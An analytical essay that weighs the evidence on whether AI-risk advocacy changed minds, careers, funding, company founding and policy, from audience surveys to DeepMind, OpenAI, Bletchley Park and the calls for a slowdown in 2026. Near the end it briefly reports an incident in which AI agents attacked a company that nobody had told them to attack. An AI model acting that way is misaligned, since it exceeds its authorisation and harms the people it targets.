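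The wide bands make individual changes hard to measure. A listener who went from 59 per cent to 61 counts as rising 20 points, from the midpoint of one band (50) to that of the next (70), while a listener who went from 41 to 59 counts as unchanged. The bands also explain how the median could rise by 20 points while the mean rose by only 6.4. The median moves from one midpoint to the next, so a few people crossing a boundary near the middle can shift it by 20 points.

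The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the matched group agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The group's mean estimate of the risk was about three times that of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, though the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would go unimpeded. People who already find an idea plausible may be easy to persuade further, or they may already be close to fully persuaded, so the general public could respond more or less strongly than this audience did.

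Finally, people may have felt some pressure to agree. They knew that Kestin and Soares would compare their answers before and after, so they could easily guess which answers would make the talk look successful. Making the poll anonymous reduced the temptation to please the speaker but did not remove it. Kestin and Soares think the changes were genuine, partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a listener swayed by a good speaker and a sympathetic audience might also report both changes.

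A debate with two equal sides had a different result. At the start of a June 2023 debate held by the Canadian series Munk Debates, about two-thirds of the audience said that AI research and development posed an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it did, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it did not. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions by the end, and that the shift was towards doubting the threat. If 3 per cent is the net change, more people may have switched in both directions. The audiences and years were different, but Soares may have benefited from answering a moderator instead of an opponent.

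### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Kestin and Soares measured change by comparing two answers from each person. In the pilot that Wilson describes in *Effective AI Outreach*, readers reported the change themselves, and 79 per cent said they had become more concerned. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. One summarised experts' fears, and another explained why machines might follow their goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, and the last told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

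Wilson did not ask about people's views before the reading. Afterwards he asked whether it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. The answer options included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned" and one "no change", so people may have guessed which answer was expected. They took an average of three minutes to complete the whole survey, including entering payment details, so they spent even less time reading.

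Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific for about $126. The friends and family do not explain the result, because even if all 20 said they were more concerned, at least 59 of the 80 strangers (74 per cent) said so too. The type of question is a bigger problem than the inclusion of friends and family.

People who are asked how their opinion has changed often report their current opinion instead. Graham and Coppock's *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021) opens with an example from a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a Senate candidate in Alabama accused of sexual misconduct. Twenty-nine per cent of voters said the allegations made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway.

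Graham and Coppock compared people's reports of how information had changed their views with the results of randomised experiments on the same information. In one case, 87 per cent of Democrats said that a harassment allegation made them less likely to vote for a Republican state legislator. The experiment found almost no effect on Democrats and a large one on Republicans. In 12 of 20 such comparisons, the reported change was in the wrong direction. A later *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* left that count unchanged.

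The same fault can inflate reports of worry. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test run after a new COVID variant appeared. In one group, 39 per cent said they had become more concerned. Another group gave their present level of concern and then guessed what it would have been without the news. Only 17 per cent of that group gave a present level higher than their guess.

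A participant in Wilson's pilot who had worried about AI for years could likewise have ticked "much more concerned" to mean "very concerned". Randomised experiments have found that reading about catastrophe makes people rate the risk higher, so Wilson is probably right about the direction. But his figure of 79 per cent is a poor measure of how many people changed or by how much.

His comparison between the four texts is fairer, because he assigned people to them at random and asked everyone the same flawed question. The story about losing control ranked first and the explanation of literal goals last. But with only 25 people reading each text, the differences could easily be due to chance.

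### Early tests of articles and videos

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory began measuring people's views before and after they saw news coverage. In the first study, which Alexia Georgiadis published in 2023, 500 Americans and Dutch people each read an article or watched a video about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent.

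In April 2023 the Observatory's follow-up study tested seven more items, each on 50 Americans. Yudkowsky's *Time* article calling for a shutdown raised the average estimate of extinction risk most, by 11 points, so his drastic demands did not stop these readers from taking the risk more seriously. *The Economist* and CNN did slightly better at raising concern, and Fox News did worst, which the study suggests was because fewer people trusted it. But another *Time* article raised estimates of extinction risk by only about 4 points, so trust in the outlet cannot explain all the differences. With 50 people per item, chance may explain some of the gap.

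Participants in both studies also listed, twice, the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Georgiadis counted someone as more aware if AI appeared only on their second list, or ranked higher there than on the first. By this measure, 40 per cent of participants in the first study became more aware. The result is hard to interpret, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will remember AI when asked to name a cause of extinction.

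The lists people made before seeing anything are more useful, because the question does not mention AI, so people cannot name it just by agreeing with a pollster. The share who listed AI rose from 6.9 per cent in December 2022 to 12.3 per cent in April 2023, an increase of 78 per cent, not the 178 per cent given in the follow-up. The Observatory has continued to ask the question, and reported results from 300 people in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* and, after the AI incidents of summer 2026, further results in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

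This is one of the few measures to have risen clearly since 2022. The titles are overstated, though, because the Observatory recruits its participants on Prolific, and people who answer online surveys for money may hear more about AI than most Americans. People can also name AI as one of three possible causes of extinction without expecting extinction to happen.

### How long a change lasts

Kestin and Soares did not question people again weeks later, nor did Wilson or the Observatory in its two studies. Georgiadis relied on earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last. Half of 40 per cent is 20 per cent, close to the 22 per cent of people who the Observatory's founder later said had lastingly changed their minds. If he calculated his figure this way, his estimate of 1.8 million converts also depends on an assumption about how long the effect lasts.

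One study of AI risk did follow up with its participants. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and asked what they thought of arguments that AI could be dangerous, such as the claim that very intelligent systems would try to avoid being shut off. Five or six months later Gates emailed 86 of them, and 82 replied, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work.

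But the follow-up has the same weakness as Wilson's pilot, because Gates asked people to judge for themselves whether they had changed. The question about beliefs allowed only yes or no, so a researcher who had become less worried could also answer yes. A long private conversation with a specialist is also very different from a magazine article.

Studies of other kinds of persuasion have measured opinions again later, with very different results. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), human persuaders moved people's opinions by 7.3 percentage points during a conversation, and AI persuaders moved them by 12.9. When most participants answered again about ten months later, the effect of human persuaders had shrunk to 0.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the effect of AI persuaders had shrunk to 1.9. By contrast, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs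 through dialogues with AI* (2024) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and that the effect was still there two months later.

If the Harvard audience's 6.4-point rise faded as much as the human persuaders' effect did, about a third of a point would remain after ten months. If it lasted as well as the change in conspiracy beliefs, most of it would remain after two months. The survey taken at the end of the evening cannot show which is more likely, so multiplying such a result by the size of an audience is not a sound way to count converts.

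Kestin and Soares collected no names or addresses, which protected people's privacy but made it impossible to ask them again. Organisers of another talk could invite people to leave an email address when they book, and send everyone the same question a month later. If the talk were oversubscribed, they could allocate seats by lottery and use those who missed out as the comparison group that Kestin and Soares lacked.

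## Effects on careers, companies and governments

The evidence on whether advocacy led people to change jobs, give money or pass laws comes from individual cases. A survey at the end of a talk cannot measure these effects, because they happen later. The people who describe the cases often have a motive to exaggerate. Advocates need results to show their donors, critics want to blame advocates for the race to build AI, and company founders like to say that they acted for the good of humanity.

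Three questions help to test such a claim: whether someone who took part in the decision says the message influenced it, whether the message came before the decision, and whether the same thing would have happened anyway. The first two can often be answered from testimony and dates. No one can observe what would have happened without the message, so the third can only be addressed by looking for other causes strong enough to have produced the same result.

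### Recruits and donors

Yudkowsky recalls deciding how to spend his life after reading Vinge's *True Names*. His own essays later had a similar effect on Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, who has said that he came across *Staring Into the Singularity* in 2009 and went to meet Yudkowsky. Tallinn became a donor to SIAI and helped found the Future of Life Institute. His case is good evidence that the essay had an effect, because he credits it himself, he donated after reading it, and so few people were making the argument in 2009 that he might not have met it elsewhere for years.

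Most of the evidence about recruits is weaker. Some people told Abramovitch that Robert Miles's videos had brought them into AI safety, and some researchers told Vael Gates that an interview had led them to do something new at work, but both groups were judging the causes of their own decisions. Accounts from people in the field also leave out everyone who watched the same videos and took a different job. A programmer who enjoys such videos may already have been looking for a way to work on AI.

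At the end of 2025, the year its book came out, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It sought $6 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Tallinn. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured the full grant. Even if the $1.8 million excludes the grant, the total was about $3.4 million, little more than half the target, despite a bestseller and millions of views.

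The book may still have moved some readers to act. Yudkowsky and Soares had asked them to protest and vote, and some may have given to other organisations. MIRI had also warned that it did not know how many of its past funders would pay for communications and policy work. Generous donations in 2020 and 2021, when it was still mainly a research organisation, had let it go six years without a fundraiser, so money given for mathematics paid for part of its campaign to warn the public.

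Advocates may have had their largest effect on funding by persuading one critic. Holden Karnofsky, who had rejected SIAI's case for donations in 2012, later changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. By 2016 he had made it a priority at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he ran, which became the field's largest funder. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory trying to build advanced AI, in the hope of influencing how it handled safety. Karnofsky had been questioning SIAI's staff since at least 2011, so his change of mind is poor evidence of how someone new to the subject might respond to a newspaper article.

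### DeepMind's first investor

An uncomfortable claim about the advocates is that their warnings sped up work towards superintelligence. Sam Altman made it in a Twitter post on 3 February 2023, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces. He thought Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped the London company DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

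Altman had no part in DeepMind's funding, so his account of it is secondhand. Demis Hassabis, who founded the company in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, has given his own account. He wanted money from Peter Thiel, who was then paying for much of SIAI's work, including the Singularity Summit. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he approached him at a party with an observation about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the *New York Times*, as quoted by Business Insider. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million.

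Two other accounts connect the meeting with the Summit. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there, that his lecture on the brain was an "alibi" for reaching Thiel, and that one of his slides carried the first public reference to DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for a biography, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that the chess conversation took place at the conference and the business pitch at Thiel's house. The accounts differ over where the two men first spoke, but they agree that Hassabis sought out Thiel and used chess to get his attention.

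Yudkowsky's personal role is less certain. The Spectator reports that he helped to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. This is compatible with Hassabis's story, since a founder can spend a year planning for an introduction that someone else arranges. Tallinn says that he invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds, not its first as people sometimes claim, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

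Mallaby doubts that DeepMind would have found the money without the Summit. He says Thiel got half the company for a "derisively small amount" because Hassabis had "no plan B", and nobody else was willing to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. A biographer has some reason to dramatize turning points, but Hassabis's year of preparation suggests that he too thought he had few alternatives. His experience with his first company, which made computer games, also supports Mallaby's view. When he looked for investors in London in the 1990s, one took him to lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader.

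The Summit probably helped DeepMind survive its first years. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his youth, and a warning about its dangers did not inspire the company. He went to the conference because Thiel, a rich donor to SIAI, would be there. SIAI mostly contributed by creating the meeting place and attracting the donor. Ideas about AI's danger and promise had brought Thiel and the other guests together, but accounts of his conversation with Hassabis describe them talking about chess.

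### How Musk and Altman came to start OpenAI

Fear of AI played a more direct part in the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had invested in both their companies. In Mallaby's account, Musk said that his plan to settle Mars was the most important project in science, because people could go there if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that if his AI wanted to follow Musk to Mars, it would build its own rocket. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to work on AI too.

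Musk then tried to buy DeepMind. Hassabis turned him down, pointing out that Musk lacked the computers the work required, and Google bought the company in early 2014 for £400 million. The next year Altman suggested to Musk that they start a rival. Mallaby says they presented it as a more virtuous alternative to Google, open and for the benefit of humanity, and that they did fear what a profit-making company might do with such a powerful technology. He also thinks Musk wanted to be the dominant industrialist of the century, so fear alone may not have led him to start the company.

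The dates support a smaller role for Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* than people often assume. Musk praised the book on Twitter in the summer of 2014, soon after it came out. But he had already talked with Hassabis and tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought the company, so he was alarmed about AI, and wanted to build it, before the book was published. It may have had more influence on Altman, who recommended it on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he and Musk announced OpenAI. Altman's praise shows that he had the argument in mind that year, but not that he would have acted differently if Bostrom had never written the book.

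Altman, a founder of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start it. Altman made that decision with Musk, so he can say what influenced him, but he was writing more than seven years later and did not explain what Yudkowsky's influence had been. Yudkowsky had also publicly criticised people like Altman in December 2022 for bringing humanity closer to extinction, and it suited Altman to reply that his critic had helped to start the company. The Spectator's repetition of the remark adds no evidence, because Altman is still the only source. His largest claim was that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to bring AGI closer. That would put Yudkowsky ahead of every scientist who made the technology work, and Altman offered nothing to support it.

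A warning about superintelligence could lead someone to try to build it. Readers of Good, Bostrom or Yudkowsky learn that a superintelligence may be possible and that whoever builds the first one could determine the future. If they also doubt that anyone can stop the work, they have a reason to do it themselves before someone worse does. Altman made nearly the same argument to Musk in a May 2015 email, which became public through a later lawsuit between them. He thought humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both men seem to have understood the advocates' case and believed much of it before they began the kind of work that Yudkowsky now wants governments to forbid.

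Altman's other recollections suggest that a small push could have mattered. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that he and his colleagues very nearly did not start OpenAI, because AGI sounded crazy and DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and reports that he remembers it as a subject that could ruin a career. If so, anyone who made AGI easier to discuss could have had a large effect on who entered the field. But founders tend to remember their chances as worse than they were. By early 2014 Google had already paid £400 million for DeepMind, whose stated aim was AGI, and Mark Zuckerberg had tried to persuade Hassabis to sell to Facebook instead.

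### Would the technology have come anyway?

The best answer to the charge of acceleration is that the main advances did not depend on either company or on the Singularity Summits. Google began its own large neural-network project in 2011. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier programs, and large technology companies began competing to hire people who understood the method. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and its rivals depend. Mallaby traces Google's interest in DeepMind partly to Google's co-founder Larry Page, whose father had been an academic working on early AI.

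Even if someone would have built these systems eventually, advocates who want more time to make AI safe have reason to care about a delay of even two years. Mallaby says DeepMind was well ahead of OpenAI and did not worry much about it until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When he visited Hassabis soon afterwards, Hassabis told him, "this is war." Without such a rival, Google might have waited longer to release its chatbots. The founding of OpenAI may therefore have done more to hurry companies into releasing products than to advance the underlying science. Nobody has produced a good estimate of how much OpenAI changed the timing, which would depend on what Google, Facebook and dozens of researchers would have done without it.

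Some people in the field argue that the outcome was better than the alternative, because without DeepMind and OpenAI the leading systems would have come from financial firms or from technology companies with no interest in the danger. Mallaby says that every early AI laboratory began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity. That is an advantage only if they stay concerned when they face competition. OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent Google from controlling the technology alone, but starting a second laboratory gave both companies a reason to hurry, much as Vinge had predicted.

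The evidence supports a narrower charge than Altman's. SIAI's conference helped one important company find money when it had few other options, and arguments like Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's influenced at least one founder of another company. The advocates probably changed who led the race and may have made it start somewhat earlier. Given what Google was already doing, there would probably have been a race without them.

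### From one sentence to Bletchley Park

Governments began to discuss the risk of human extinction from AI in 2023. Price noted that the question had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is the message most likely to have brought it there, and it clearly reached two leaders, who quoted it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did so in her annual address to the Parliament in September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, did so in a speech the week before the summit, and also told listeners that the risk was not something to lose sleep over yet.

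The timing also fits, since the Center published the statement on 30 May and Sunak announced the summit about a week later. But he had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and his office's account of that meeting mentioned existential threats. All three men later signed the statement. They may have mattered more than the text, because they had Sunak's attention before it was published.

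Sunak would probably have held some kind of international meeting on AI anyway, because ChatGPT had made AI a subject on which every government needed a policy, and he wanted Britain to be a centre of both the AI industry and its regulation. But a meeting arranged only to promote British industry would probably not have concentrated on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Governments usually invite experts to discuss jobs, privacy and investment, and critics complained that these subjects got too little time at Bletchley. The statement and its signatories therefore probably had more influence on the agenda than on the decision to meet.

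Yudkowsky's more drastic message drew attention but had less visible effect. After his article calling for a shutdown came up at a White House press briefing, he appeared on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas. TIME (2023) reports that he had begun this round of interviews expecting to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void" and was surprised that people listened. The podcast interview fell far short of a worldwide ban, but it suggests that the demand for airstrikes had not made him an outcast, as some of his allies had feared.

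### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Few researchers have asked American officials the same questions before and after the warnings of 2023. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues did so for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), surveying elected officials of counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. They received 524 complete responses in April and May 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, and *Time* published Yudkowsky's article.

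Support for regulation rose sharply, especially among Republicans:

| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The two surveys questioned different people, so they cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans (59 per cent, compared with 55), which should have lowered support, so a change in the party balance does not explain the rise. The evidence that support rose more in one party than in the other is weaker, because the difference was not statistically significant.

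Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in these officials' support for any specific policy, or in what they expected AI to do to jobs, democracy, surveillance, the risk of war or anything else on the list. Their expectations should have become gloomier if the warnings had persuaded them. But the officials do seem to have become surer that the government should do something about AI.

Two features of the survey make that result less clear. The questions covered the years 2025 to 2050 and did not ask about extinction or loss of control, so officials could have become more worried about a takeover without it showing in their answers. Each official also answered only five of the 15 questions about specific policies, so each question got about 170 answers per survey, which makes small changes hard to detect.

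Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other influences, but noted that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the general surge in regulation. ChatGPT seems the more likely cause here too, because most officials could have tried it or seen a constituent use it, but only some would have read an open letter. Their data might allow a better test, because the Center for AI Safety published its statement three weeks after the second survey began and three weeks before it ended. If officials who answered in June were noticeably more supportive of regulation than those who answered in May, the statement would be a plausible reason. If the two groups gave the same answers, the statement probably had little immediate effect on them.

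Across both surveys, 54 per cent of local officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought their government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

### What the new laws were about

The same paper reports that members of Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before. State legislators introduced 191, an increase of 440 per cent, and passed 14 of them. The pause letter and the statement on extinction came out the same year, which someone could cite to credit the advocates.

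The contents of the state laws suggest that warnings about superintelligence had little influence on them. States passed rules on police use of AI, on profiling, and on faked images in political advertising, or set up groups to study AI. These laws deal with harms that people could already see, and legislators who had heard of chatbots and deepfakes but never of superintelligence would probably have passed nearly the same ones. The European Union's AI Act began even earlier, when the Commission proposed it in 2021.

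The advocates' influence is easier to see in rules aimed at the most powerful systems. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included new standards for safety and security, along with protections for citizens and workers. People who feared a catastrophe also helped to draft SB 1047, the California bill whose wording Soares and his friend argued over. The case for their influence on the bill is strong because the drafters can say why they wrote it, their concern came before it, and a bill on that subject was unlikely to appear without people like them. The governor vetoed the bill, so the advocates influenced what legislators voted on but did not change the law.

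### Members of Congress and a bestseller

MIRI reported in its 2025 fundraising appeal that several members of Congress had said the book by Yudkowsky and Soares had "a valuable impact on their thinking". It also said its conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier, but that it remained to be seen how much of this would lead to action. The timing is consistent with the book having had an effect, and the members are well placed to say what influenced them. But politicians are often polite to authors who visit them, and MIRI, which was asking for money, did not name the members or say what had changed in their thinking.

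Votes, bills and public statements would be better evidence. The evidence would be strong if a member who had never mentioned superintelligence began proposing limits on it soon after reading the book, and gave the book's reasons. The dates matter because some politicians are already worried, like the official whom Soares met at dinner. A book may reassure such a person that it is safe to speak but leave his beliefs unchanged, which could still help a campaign.

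Officials evidently want MIRI's technical advice. In late 2025 a committee of the Canadian House of Commons asked Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, to testify, and the scientific advisers to the United Nations Secretary-General asked Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher, to speak about how countries could check one another's AI development. Members of MIRI's policy team also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI in 2024 and 2025. Work on the code began before the book came out, so MIRI's expertise on treaties and computer chips probably explains some of this access better than the book's sales do.

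### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

By autumn 2026 some of the people building the most advanced AI were asking for a slowdown, which advocates had demanded since the pause letter of 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that company leaders wanted to give regulation time to catch up. Dario Amodei's essay came after a warning from his company's employees and two months after a break-in at Hugging Face.

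The break-in is a strong alternative explanation to the advocates' arguments. Altman and Amodei had publicly acknowledged the danger by signing a statement about extinction in May 2023, but they kept building larger systems for three years, so the arguments alone had not been enough. By the summer of 2026, their models were more capable, and agents had attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

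Still, the incident does not fully explain the executives' response. When hackers break into a company, people usually demand better security at that company. Executives who instead ask a whole industry to slow down must already think that such an incident could be an early sign of something worse, as advocates had been saying for more than twenty years. The employees' warning may also reflect the advocates' influence. Some people join AI companies because they worry about the technology, so an essay or video that led them to join years ago may influence a company from the inside. Nobody knows how often this happens, and nobody has shown which arguments these employees had read or how much weight Amodei gave to their warning.

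Company interests are a third explanation. A business that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if they all slow down, the leaders keep their lead and everyone saves some of the cost of competing. Rules that large companies can afford to follow may also keep smaller ones out. A call for everyone to slow down is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than a costly step that a company takes without waiting for its rivals, though none of this proves that Amodei or Altman is insincere.

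President Trump opposed slowing down AI development because he thought China would gain an advantage. Polls showed that two-thirds of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI, which gave him some reason to reconsider. But most voters were not choosing candidates on the issue of superintelligence, and before the November 2026 midterm elections, the AI dispute that featured most in major races was over data centres. MIRI had hoped that politicians would respond to worried voters, but a candidate could please many of them just by opposing a data centre. That might delay a few of the data centres used to train AI, but a company that loses one site can look for another.
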